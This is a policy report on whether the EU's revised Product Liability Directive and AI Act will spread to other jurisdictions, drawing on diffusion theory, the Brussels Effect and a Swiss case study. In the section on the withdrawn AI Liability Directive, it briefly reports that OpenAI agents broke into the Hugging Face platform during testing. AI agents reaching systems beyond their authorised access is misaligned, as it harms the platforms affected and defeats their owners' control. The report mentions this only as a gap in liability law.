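# Will EU AI Liability Rules Spread Globally? What Research on Policy Diffusion Predicts

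## The EU's AI liability and safety rules, and what it means for them to spread

The European Union governs artificial intelligence with two kinds of law. Liability rules determine who pays when an AI system harms someone. Safety rules set out what a company must do before and after it releases a system. The main liability law is the revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853 (the 2024 Directive). It makes manufacturers of software, including AI, pay for harm caused by defects in their products, however careful they were. The main safety law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, whose duties take effect in stages between 2025 and 2028. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in October 2025.

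Lawyers and political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's choice of a policy changes the chance that others adopt it. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels Effect" for one form of it, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU through the attraction of its market. Whether EU rules spread matters more than usual for AI, because most of the companies that build the most capable models are based outside the EU.

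### One injury under two kinds of rule

Suppose a company in California sells a phone app that uses AI to recommend insulin doses. The app runs on a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, licensed from a larger developer. A woman in Lyon takes a dose the app recommends. It is far too high, and she suffers lasting brain damage.

Safety rules cover whether the company tested the system, documented it and planned for failures before the woman opened the app. If it didn't, a regulator can fine the company or order the app off the market, but the woman gets none of that money. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) summarises an interview in which Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament (MEP) who helped negotiate the AI Act, made the same point, that fines can punish a breach and still leave the victim without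 compensation.

To get compensation, she needs a liability rule. Under strict liability, she has to show that the app was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the company was careless. Under fault-based liability, she has to show carelessness, for example that the company skipped a test any competent firm would have run. That is hard with AI because she cannot see how the company built the system, and sometimes nobody in the company can say why it produced that dose.

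Safety and liability rules also differ in timing. A safety rule can set conditions that a company must meet before its product may enter the EU. Under a liability rule, the company can start selling at once and owes nothing unless someone gets hurt and brings a claim.

### What the 2024 Directive contains

The 2024 Directive replaces the EU's first Product Liability Directive, 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive), which a number of countries outside the EU copied. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A May 2026 corrigendum to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) made that date one day earlier. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules, so courts will apply both sets of rules for years.

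The 1985 directive left room for argument over whether software is a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product, whether it is installed on a phone, runs in the cloud or is supplied by subscription. The provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information and bare source code are not products, so the Directive covers an insulin app but not an e-book with a misprinted dosing table. Chatbots are harder to classify because the harm they do often consists in wrong advice, and courts will have to decide whether that is a defect in the software or only bad information.

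The woman in Lyon can sue the Californian company itself, but she may struggle to enforce a French judgment in California. She can therefore also sue the product's importer or the company's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, she can sue a fulfilment service provider, a firm that stores and ships goods, though that is little use to someone who downloaded an app. A distributor also becomes liable if it fails to name a responsible firm within a month of her request. An online platform is liable too if an ordinary buyer would have taken it for the supplier.

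If a defect in the underlying model made the app defective, the model's developer is also liable, as the manufacturer of a component, and the woman can claim the full sum from either company. A firm that puts its own name on someone else's system also counts as a manufacturer, and ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this rule to businesses that sell AI agents under their own brand. Neither a contract, including terms of service, nor national law may exclude or cap what the injured person can claim.

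A product is defective when it lacks the safety that people can rightly expect or that the law demands. The difficult case for AI is a system that was safe when sold but changed later. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale. That defence now fails if the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, so long as the manufacturer still controls the product. It keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. The European Parliament and Council also stated in the preamble that a manufacturer should be liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. They did not impose a duty to issue updates. When continuous learning substantially modifies a system, the law treats the result as a new product, and the usual ten-year limit on claims restarts.

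The biggest changes from the 1985 directive concern proof. An injured person still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. But once she has made her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as long as the disclosure is proportionate and trade secrets are protected. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. This is a large change in countries where litigants have few rights to the other side's documents. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of all 27 member states, Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes further than Belgian procedure does.

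Several presumptions then make her case easier to prove. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence, if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once she has shown a defect, the court must presume causation if the injury is typical of that defect. The presumption that matters most for machine learning covers cases where, even after disclosure, technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. She then needs to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely, and she does not have to explain how the model works internally. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. How much they help will depend on how judges interpret "excessive difficulties", a phrase no court has yet applied.

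The Directive covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property other than the defective product itself, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used professionally. Only natural persons can claim. Pure financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability on their own. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Strict liability under the Directive would not change that, because those losses are purely financial.

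The Directive limits AI developers' liability by excluding free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for the defect, but the volunteers who wrote the software are not. Supply counts as commercial if the supplier charges a price or takes users' personal data for purposes beyond improving the software's security or compatibility. Giving a model away to win customers for paid services also looks commercial, but the text does not settle the case.

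The development-risk defence frees a manufacturer from liability if it can prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what the company itself knew, and it applies for as long as the product stays under the manufacturer's control. Developers of large models could rely heavily on this defence, since they often cannot predict how a model will fail. But the preamble's remark about products that can develop unexpected behaviour counts against them. A developer that knows its system may behave in ways no one expects will find it awkward to argue that a defect was undiscoverable, although a court could still accept that argument for a particular flaw.

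### National law at the deadline

Each EU state has to turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft legislation, seven at an early stage, and five with no known progress (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain). Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, then scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release from that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirms that the law passed. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky 2026), a blog post by an Austrian software developer.

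If a member state is late in transposing a directive, an injured person cannot enforce the directive against a private company in the meantime. Judges must interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as they can, but they cannot create a disclosure duty that the law lacks.

Even the states that are on time have not produced identical laws. The Directive aims at maximum harmonisation, so states may be neither stricter nor more lenient than its text except where it allows. It lets them choose whether to keep the development-risk defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine states that keep it, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft leaves it out. Other differences seem to go beyond what the Directive allows. Reed Smith found that Finland and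 Sweden use softer words than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to obtain. Denmark wants to keep its own fault-based liability for distributors alongside the Directive. If governments with a legal duty to copy the text depart from it this much, word-for-word copying is a demanding standard for governments with no such duty.

### The liability law that the Commission withdrew

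The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed on 28 September 2022, addressed claims based on carelessness. It would have made claims under national fault-based law easier to prove, without creating a new right to compensation. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a running history of the proposal, describes the two devices: a rebuttable presumption of causation in favour of people harmed by an AI system, and a power for courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Someone whose loan application an AI system refused on discriminatory grounds could have benefited, where national law recognises that harm. The 2024 Directive gives that person no claim. The proposal was also milder than the strict liability for operators of high-risk AI that Parliament had wanted in 2020.

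MEPs suspended work on the directive until the AI Act was complete. In September 2024 a study from Parliament's research service recommended that the directive cover general-purpose models and eventually become a regulation on software liability in general. But the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. In May the Internal Market Committee adopted an opinion rejecting the text as premature, by 32 votes to 15 according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October. On 3 December 2025 the Legal Affairs Committee voted overwhelmingly not to challenge the withdrawal in court. Bertuzzi (2025) judges in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* that this vote probably ended the proposal for good.

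Commissioner Jozef Síkela explained the withdrawal to Parliament in October 2026, saying that the Commission had supported the directive but that national governments in the Council were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the decision to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. The two explanations are compatible, since a Commission that wanted fewer rules had little reason to keep pushing for one that governments did not want.

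In a plenary debate on global AI governance on 22 October 2026, Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a broader liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. The 2024 Directive covers only products on the market or in service, and it compensates only natural persons. It would therefore give nothing to a company in the position of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that OpenAI agents broke into during testing in the summer of 2026. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

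Arba Kokalari, a Swedish MEP from the centre-right, answered that the AI Act was already a full rulebook and that the Greens and Socialists were living on a different planet. Her political family is divided on this. Axel Voss, a German conservative who was responsible for drafting Parliament's position on the directive before the Commission withdrew it, proposed in the same debate an international inspection regime for AI that would include liability requirements.

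Síkela defended the withdrawal and pointed to the AI Act and the 2024 Directive as sufficient for some aspects of liability. Only the Commission can propose EU legislation of this kind, so MEPs who want a new law can only press for one. Meanwhile, fault-based claims over AI fall under each member state's tort law (Baker McKenzie, 2026). In *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*, written two weeks after the debate, Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026) still found no general EU regime of civil liability for AI. A foreign legislature that wanted to copy EU rules on fault-based AI liability would have only the withdrawn draft to work from.

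### What the AI Act requires, and what the EU has postponed

The EU has more rules on AI safety than on AI liability that could spread abroad. The AI Act normally requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations, must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft or attack. In the insulin case, these duties fall on the developer of the underlying model. If that model were free and open-source and carried no systemic risk, the developer would not have to keep the documentation or inform the companies that build on it.

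Providers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI), a voluntary document that several large developers have signed. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code's Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The commitment requires providers to assign four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), describe them in the Safety and Security Framework that the Code requires, and give the people in those roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

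The duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them, by demanding information and imposing fines, only on 2 August 2026. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that the Commission sent its first requests to companies about three weeks later, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were reportedly among the recipients. Enforcement is therefore only a few months old, so foreign governments waiting to see how the regime performs have little evidence so far.

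The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that Parliament approved in June 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties cover AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The deadline for sensitive uses had been August 2026. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), presents the package as help for companies that keeps the law's main provisions and its risk-based approach.

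The delay weakens the liability side too. Under the 2024 Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety rule, but a company cannot break the high-risk duties until they apply. If the insulin app counts as high-risk AI because it is a medical device, the woman in Lyon would have to show a breach of medical-device law instead, or do without that presumption.

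### What would count as spreading

EU rules can reach beyond the EU in two ways. A de jure effect occurs when other governments write EU-like rules into their own law. A de facto effect occurs when companies follow EU rules outside the EU even though no local law requires them to. If the developer of the insulin app's model runs the evaluations the AI Act requires once and ships the same model everywhere, patients in Toronto benefit from a de facto effect. If Canada's parliament then requires those evaluations by law, that is a de jure effect.

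The idea of de facto spread fits safety rules better than liability rules. A company can follow a testing duty anywhere, but in a country whose law gives victims no claim, it would compensate them only voluntarily. Without foreign legislation, the most EU liability rules can do abroad is lead a company to make its product safer for everyone.

For de jure effects a yes-or-no answer would hide too much, so it helps to grade foreign laws on a scale of four outcomes.

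| Outcome | What the foreign law looks like | Example from software liability |
|---|---|---|
| Copied text | Its provisions track the EU's wording or structure | A statute repeats the Directive's conditions for presuming a defect |
| Copied principle | The wording is local, but the record shows that lawmakers took the idea from the EU | A reform makes software a product, and its official commentary cites the Directive as a model |
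| Independent convergence | The rule is similar, but it grew from domestic sources | A court extends its own product-liability precedents to an AI app |
| Divergence | The law goes another way, or lawmakers decide against such a rule | A statute shields AI developers from strict liability |

Only copied text and copied principle count as diffusion. Independent convergence may leave an injured person just as well off, but it would have happened without the EU. Copied principle and convergence are the hardest to tell apart, because similar laws are not evidence of copying. American courts developed strict product liability in the 1960s, two decades before the 1985 Directive, so an American judge could hold an AI company strictly liable without ever having heard of the EU's version. Evidence of copying has to come from other sources, such as official commentaries, the order of events, or quirks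 of EU drafting that appear in a foreign text. A country can also fall in different rows for liability and for safety.

How much the spread of EU rules changes for AI depends mostly on whether they reach a few host jurisdictions, the countries and states where frontier developers have their headquarters. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, which makes the state a host jurisdiction in its own right, alongside the United States as a whole. China has DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, among others, and Google DeepMind runs its research from London. The EU has few frontier developers, and the best known is Mistral in Paris. Kokalari argued from this in the October debate that Europe has to lead in developing AI if it wants to shape the world's rules for it. The EU can still set conditions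 for access to its own market, but an EU-style law passed by the United States, California, China or the UK would bind developers at home, including for models they never sell in Europe.

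## Why governments copy foreign rules, and why liability differs from product standards

Governments can adopt similar laws independently, so researchers who study policy diffusion start by assuming that each government decided on its own. They drop that assumption only if conditions inside each country fail to explain which countries adopted a law and when. *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) took this approach to the spread of privatisation, open capital markets and democracy in the 1980s and 1990s. Cheaper transport and communication had given every country a reason to open its economy, but countries opened at very different speeds. Simmons and colleagues argued that governments were also reacting to one another, and described four mechanisms: coercion, competition, learning and emulation.

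### Coercion, competition, learning and emulation

In coercion, a strong country, or an organisation it influences, changes what a weaker country stands to gain or lose, for example by attaching conditions to loans or trade or, in extreme cases, by threatening force. The EU comes closest to this when it requires countries to adopt its law before they join. To demonstrate coercion, a researcher must identify the coercer and show that it wanted the policy and that the adopters depended on it. Motives can still be hard to read, because some governments seem to take International Monetary Fund loans because they want the conditions attached.

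Competition spreads rules between rough equals. A country changes its rules because a rival for the same investors or export customers has changed its own. The new policy does not have to be better, as long as investors believe it is. Developing countries, for example, were much more likely to sign treaties protecting foreign investors once their closest competitors had done so. Most research on competition is about governments loosening rules, but where a rule controls entry to a rich market, competition can push governments to tighten theirs.

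A government can learn from a foreign law only after the law has produced results. It then revises its estimate of what the same law would do at home. Governments can also learn badly. When rich countries cut public employment in the 1980s and 1990s, their governments acted on evidence that cuts helped the economy and gave little weight to evidence to the contrary.

A government emulates when it copies a law because respected countries, peers or experts treat it as the proper thing to have, whether or not anyone has shown that it works. Shared language, religion, history and professional networks make this more likely. Emulation can also lead a country to adopt laws it cannot apply. Many countries ratified International Labour Organization treaties on welfare rights, but welfare spending rose as a result only in developed countries.

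Simmons and colleagues studied who adopts a policy and when. Claims about how closely the wording follows the original are inferences from how each mechanism works.

| Mechanism | Who adopts | When | How closely the text follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Countries that depend on the EU for trade, aid or membership | When the EU asks, or when talks open | Closely on points the EU checks, loosely elsewhere |
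| Competition | Countries whose firms chase the same investors or buyers | Soon after a close rival moves | Closely on whatever investors or buyers notice |
| Learning | Countries with similar problems | After the law has produced visible results | Selectively, keeping the parts that worked |
| Emulation | Countries with ties of language, legal tradition or expertise | Often before there are any results | Closely on paper, less so in use |

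To tell the mechanisms apart, researchers record the year each country adopted a law and control for domestic conditions such as income. They then test whether adoption is linked to dependence on a powerful country, the choices of close competitors, the law's success elsewhere, or cultural ties. *The International Diffusion of Competition Laws* applies tests of this kind to competition statutes adopted between 1955 and 2009, which resemble AI law more than privatisation does. The method needs many adoptions to work well, and there are still too few AI laws.

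With few cases, researchers have to trace how a particular law came about. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, studied the Commission's draft of the AI Act and recommended checking which country acted first and whether a specific path leads from the EU to the foreign law. The order of events can mislead, because foreign officials were discussing the AI Act long before it passed, and a country could have copied it before then. The EU is also not always first. In 2018, California passed a law requiring certain bots to disclose that they are bots, so a country that now requires chatbots to identify themselves may be following California. Official statements are better evidence. For example, Ma Xiuhong, a former Chinese vice-minister of commerce, said that China's Antimonopoly Law had borrowed from European competition law in various respects.

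### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford first set out her theory in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and gave a shorter version in *Exporting Standards* (2014). It explains how companies can spread EU rules abroad when five conditions hold, without the EU threatening or persuading any foreign government.

The EU's market must be too valuable for companies to leave. This depends on the value of access compared with the cost of adjusting, so the EU's influence differs between industries. EU rules on recyclable parts and heavy metals in cars had little effect on American manufacturers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but Korean and Japanese manufacturers with large European sales adapted. The EU also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them. And it must want strict rules, because a company that meets the strictest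 standard will usually satisfy laxer ones too.

The fourth condition is that the target of the rule cannot move away, which Bradford calls inelasticity. Consumers stay in Europe when regulation tightens, whereas a tax on financial transactions could send trading elsewhere. Finally, production must be non-divisible, meaning that a company cannot keep separate versions for separate markets, or would lose money by doing so. The obstacle may be technical, a matter of scale economies, or legal, as when two companies cannot merge in one country and remain separate in another. Bradford said in an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), that non-divisibility is the condition most important to the theory's analysis.

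If all five conditions hold, EU rules spread de facto, meaning that companies follow them outside the EU without being legally required to. The rules may then spread de jure, as other governments adopt them into law, because exporters that already bear the cost of EU rules have a reason to lobby their own governments to impose the same cost on domestic rivals. Bradford notes that other countries often keep their own rules while their companies follow the EU's.

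Marco Almada, a law professor in Madrid, doubts that the conditions hold for the AI Act. In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (2025), he repeats an argument he made with Anca Radu that the EU has only limited powers over fundamental rights, so its AI rules may not be the strictest available. He adds that companies can lobby for or against similar rules at home, and may oppose them if they find the EU rules too cumbersome or can comply by making a separate European version.

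### When one global version pays

Whether a company makes that separate version is a matter of arithmetic, which Siegmann and Anderljung set out as a comparison of profits. Take a company that has decided to stay in the EU and has already paid the one-off costs of compliance there. If it sells the compliant version everywhere, it pays any extra cost per customer outside the EU, perhaps offset by what those customers will pay for a safer product. If it keeps two versions, it avoids that cost but has to build and maintain both. In simplified form, one global version pays when

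D > (c − b) × Q

Here D is the cost of keeping two versions, c is the compliance cost per unit, b is the extra amount foreign customers will pay for a compliant unit, and Q is the number of units sold outside the EU. The difference c − b is the net unit cost of compliance. The formula omits the one-off cost of meeting the EU rule because the company pays it either way.

Suppose the maker of the insulin app has 400,000 subscribers outside the EU. EU rules lead it to have nurses review unusual recommendations, which costs €9 per subscriber per year. Subscribers outside the EU would pay €4 more a year for an app with that review, so extending it to them has a net cost of €5 each, or €2 million a year. Keeping a second version without the review would cost €3 million a year, so the company sells one version, and patients in Toronto get the review too. If subscribers outside the EU would pay nothing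 extra, the net cost rises to €9 each, or €3.6 million a year, and the company keeps a second version without the review for them. Selling one version is cheaper as long as the net cost is below €7.50 per subscriber.

Sales outside the EU can also determine whether the company sells one version or two. At a net cost of €5, it would switch to two once it had more than 600,000 subscribers there. A company that grows faster outside the EU than inside it therefore has more and more reason to sell two versions.

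For AI, the value of D depends largely on how early in development the two versions must diverge. Siegmann and Anderljung call this split "forking". If a rule affects a model's training data, two versions may require two training runs, which is very expensive for a frontier model. A rule that only requires a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI changes the interface and costs little to confine to Europe. In response to a 2018 revision of the rules on driver assistance, Tesla used a software update to limit Autopilot in Europe but not elsewhere.

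The value of c depends on whether the work grows with the number of users. A developer can test and document a model once for everyone, but human oversight and content moderation need more staff as use grows. A 2021 report estimated that Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 moderators. The formula therefore predicts that testing is more likely to spread globally than human review, even when one law requires both.

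It also assumes that a product that satisfies EU law is legal everywhere else, and it leaves out the option of launching late in Europe or not at all.

### Four channels into foreign law

Companies' choices are only one of the routes by which EU rules enter foreign statutes. Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish four.

In the blueprint channel, a foreign government copies EU law because it expects the law to serve its own aims. This combines learning and emulation. Copying is more likely when the problem is already on the government's agenda, when the EU has legislated first, and when the EU promotes its text abroad. Governments can use a blueprint as soon as a draft exists, and because nobody checks the copy, they can copy only some parts. This channel was expected to matter most for AI.

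In the multilateralism channel, rules spread through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where the EU has long had influence, and through agreements by which two countries recognise each other's product approvals. This channel usually spreads definitions, principles or technical standards, and it is slow because many governments have to agree. The United States and China now treat AI standards as a national security matter, which leaves the EU less room to shape them.

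The de facto channel is the lobbying that Bradford describes. It should produce laws only after large companies have complied with the EU's, and those laws should match the EU's on the points that cost exporters most. The idea is plausible but has little evidence. Siegmann and Anderljung found one clear case, in which companies subject to an EU environmental audit scheme helped turn it into an international standard, ISO 14001, in 1996. Stricter Californian rules have more often led to US federal rules in this way.

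In the conditionality channel, the EU offers a benefit to countries with equivalent rules. The clearest example is the adequacy decision, which lets personal data flow freely to a country whose privacy law the Commission finds protective enough. A country that wants this benefit will follow EU law closely on the points the Commission assesses. The AI Act offers no comparable benefit to countries that copy it, which is one reason to be careful about using the spread of EU privacy law to predict the spread of EU AI rules.

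The political scientist Ben Crum thinks this picture gives the EU too central a place. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) draws on experimentalist governance, a theory developed by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. In this theory, no government sets the rules for the others. Each tries its own approach to a problem nobody fully understands, watches how the others fare, and borrows what seems useful. Crum argues that this suits AI better than it suited data protection, because the risks of AI are much less certain and because the AI Act mostly sets procedures and leaves their content open. If he is right, we would expect foreign AI laws to combine pieces from several countries, and the EU to amend its own law in response to experience abroad.

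### What a government gains by copying liability law

Few of these mechanisms work for liability. A foreign government gains something by copying EU data law. The AI Act puts its conditions on companies, so a government that copies it gains no special access, although it spares its exporters from meeting two conflicting sets of requirements. Liability law sets no conditions for market entry. An American company can sell an app in France regardless of how an American court would treat an accident involving it, and a stricter law at home would not improve its position in France.

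Developers also have reason to lobby differently on testing and liability laws. A developer that already tests its models to EU standards has a reason to ask its home country to make testing compulsory, because it loses nothing and its domestic rivals have to catch up. But it has a reason to oppose a strict liability law at home, even if it already faces strict liability in Europe, because the law would expose it to a new set of claims.

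Europeans can also benefit from EU law without foreign governments copying it. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II, determines which country's law applies when courts in EU states other than Denmark hear cases about cross-border injuries. For defective products, courts normally apply the law of the country where the injured person lived at the time, if the product was marketed there. Otherwise, they apply the law of the country where the person acquired the product or, failing that, where the damage occurred, in each case only if the product was marketed there. The woman in Lyon can therefore rely on French law, including the rules France adopts to implement the 2024 Directive, against a company in California.

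The court instead applies the law of the company's own country if the company could not reasonably have foreseen that its product, or one of the same type, would be marketed in France. It can also apply another country's law if the case is manifestly more closely connected with that country. A company that offers its app to French users will struggle to use the first exception. The product rule seems to work well in practice. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) found only marginal and largely academic problems with it.

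Rome II decides which law applies but not which court hears the case. It does not bind American judges, so if the woman sued in California, the court would use its own rules to choose the law. If she won in Lyon, she might still have trouble collecting damages. A Californian statute that copied the Directive would not solve either problem, because it would mainly govern injuries in California.

Under the same regulation, EU liability law does not normally apply to harm suffered outside Europe. If a French app sold in Canada harms a patient in Toronto and the patient sues in France, the French court will normally apply the law in force in Toronto. Such patients benefit only indirectly, if the company makes the app safer for everyone because Europeans can claim compensation.

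### A precaution that is worth buying only if others copy

Whether people outside Europe get that benefit depends on how much of the harm occurs in Europe. Suppose a developer can spend €30 million on further training that halves the rate of dangerous errors in its model. Without that training, the developer expects the model to cause €20 million of harm in the EU and €80 million elsewhere. The training would prevent €50 million of harm worldwide, which is more than it costs.

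The developer compares the price with what it would save in compensation. It pays for all the harm in the EU but only a quarter elsewhere, because injured people there must prove carelessness and most fail or never try.

| Liability rule | Developer pays without the precaution | Developer pays with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of carelessness everywhere | €25 million | €12.5 million | €12.5 million |
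| Strict liability in the EU only | €40 million | €20 million | €20 million |
| Strict liability everywhere | €100 million | €50 million | €50 million |

If only the EU has strict liability, a €30 million precaution saves the developer €20 million in liability, so the developer doesn't buy it. If the other countries copy the EU rule, the precaution saves €50 million and the developer buys it. The developer would break even if it had to pay for a third of the harm that the precaution prevents outside the EU.

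The middle row also shows when the EU can change the developer's behavior on its own. If the precaution cost €15 million, the developer would not buy it under the old rules but would buy it once the EU adopted strict liability, making users everywhere safer. This de facto effect of liability law occurs only for precautions that cost between €12.5 million and €20 million, and it assumes that the developer cannot cheaply protect its European users alone. If it could do that for €4 million, it would save €10 million and come out €6 million ahead, compared with €5 million for the precaution that covers everyone. Users elsewhere would then be no safer.

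If the harm outside Europe is divided equally among eight countries, each one that copies the EU rule adds €3.75 million to what the developer saves by buying the €30 million precaution. If two countries copy it, the saving reaches only €27.5 million, and the developer does not buy the precaution. A third brings the saving to €31.25 million, so the developer buys it, and the other five countries get a safer product without changing their laws. Each government therefore has some reason to wait for the others. The only certain gain from copying the rule is compensation for its own residents.

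Who pays that compensation matters politically. In a country that imports its AI, strict liability moves money from foreign companies to local victims. In a jurisdiction where AI companies are based, much of the money comes from local companies, which can lobby against the law. They may threaten to leave, although moving would not help them under a rule like Rome II, since the applicable law depends on where the injured person lives. A legislature may still fear that they will leave, because governments respond to what investors believe.

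The example assumes that the developer reacts to expected claims, which is disputed. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a model developer far removed from users may find few cheap ways to prevent harm, so it may prefer to buy insurance, raise its prices, or pass the risk by contract to the firms that build on its model. They conclude that liability is most likely to change products worldwide if it leads developers to change how they train a model, or to take measures with mostly fixed costs, such as monitoring a model after release.

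### The case for copying without market pull

More than a dozen countries outside the EU copied or drew on the 1985 Directive, although doing so gave them no market access. Market pull alone does not readily explain this, since it would lead one to expect EU liability law to stay in the EU.

Siegmann and Anderljung, relying on the comparative lawyer Mathias Reimann, give two reasons why countries copied the Directive rather than American product liability law. The Directive was short and available in many languages, while the American law was spread over the case law of fifty states. American law also had a reputation for frequent lawsuits and large awards, which made the European version look safer. Bradford similarly argues that EU law in general is precise and detailed, and that copying it lets a country with few experienced regulators use work that a better-resourced authority has already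 done. A legislature that is modernising its civil code may also want a product liability law because modern codes have one, a form of emulation that does not require exports to the EU.

This objection defeats the claim that liability law cannot spread without a market-access requirement. It is less clear whether the objection applies to the 2024 Directive. The new text is longer, and its most important provisions concern evidence. A country can add software to its definition of "product" in one line, but an order to disclose technical documents has to fit the country's court procedure.

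A borrowed liability law may also do less than the original. Bradford notes that the EU, unlike the US, relies on regulation in advance rather than private lawsuits to deter companies from selling dangerous products. A country that copies the Directive without the safety rules therefore gets only part of the EU's system. For example, the Directive presumes that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety rules, but this presumption would rarely apply in a country with few such rules.

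### What the evidence can test

If market pull drives copying, countries that export more to the EU should copy its rules sooner and more closely. This link should be strongest where the EU rewards governments directly, as it does with data protection. Whether and when countries copy EU liability law should depend instead on their legal traditions and the timing of their code reforms. If countries that export more to the EU were much more likely to adopt its liability rules, that would count against this report's argument from Rome II.

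The timing of adoption can separate learning from emulation. No court has yet applied the 2024 Directive, and the first important judgments are probably years away. A government that copies it in 2027 will have no results to learn from, so it will be acting on the EU's reputation or on its own reading of the text. If governments instead wait and adopt only the parts that worked, their behavior would fit both learning and Crum's account.

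Jurisdictions that host AI developers will probably be slower to adopt EU-style strict liability for AI than countries that mainly import AI. If California or China does hold developers strictly liable, the reasoning will probably come mostly from domestic statutes and precedents. Wording borrowed from EU law would be evidence against this prediction.

Developers' lobbying is another test of the de facto channel. Developers that comply with the AI Act should be more willing to accept similar safety duties at home than strict liability. If they oppose both equally, the channel is not working. Companies are also likely to apply model evaluations, documentation and changes to training worldwide, but to limit interface labels, disabled features and human review to the EU more often.

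## Switzerland: how much EU law a non-member adopts by choice

Switzerland can be used to test these predictions within one country. It belongs to neither the EU nor the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends most of the single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The Swiss parliament can therefore ignore EU law except where a treaty binds the country, but it has copied a good deal of it. Since the early 1990s, Switzerland has faced EU rules on liability, product safety and now AI. Its legal system and dependence on EU trade were broadly the same each time, so any differences in its responses probably come from the type of rule or the politics at the time.

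### A check on every new law

In 1988 the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, proposed to keep Swiss law compatible with European Community law only in fields with cross-border effects, such as product rules. It also began to screen its own bills for compatibility, and the explanatory report that goes to parliament with a bill now has a chapter on EU law. A bill can still depart from EU law, but parliament will usually know when it does.

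Swiss lawyers use the term *autonomer Nachvollzug*, or autonomous adoption, for copying EU law without a treaty duty to do so. Switzerland's main motive was economic, since differences between Swiss and EU rules cost exporters money. Copying reduces that cost, but Switzerland needs a treaty to secure access to the EU market, because the EU does not have to accept a Swiss rule as equivalent even when the wording matches.

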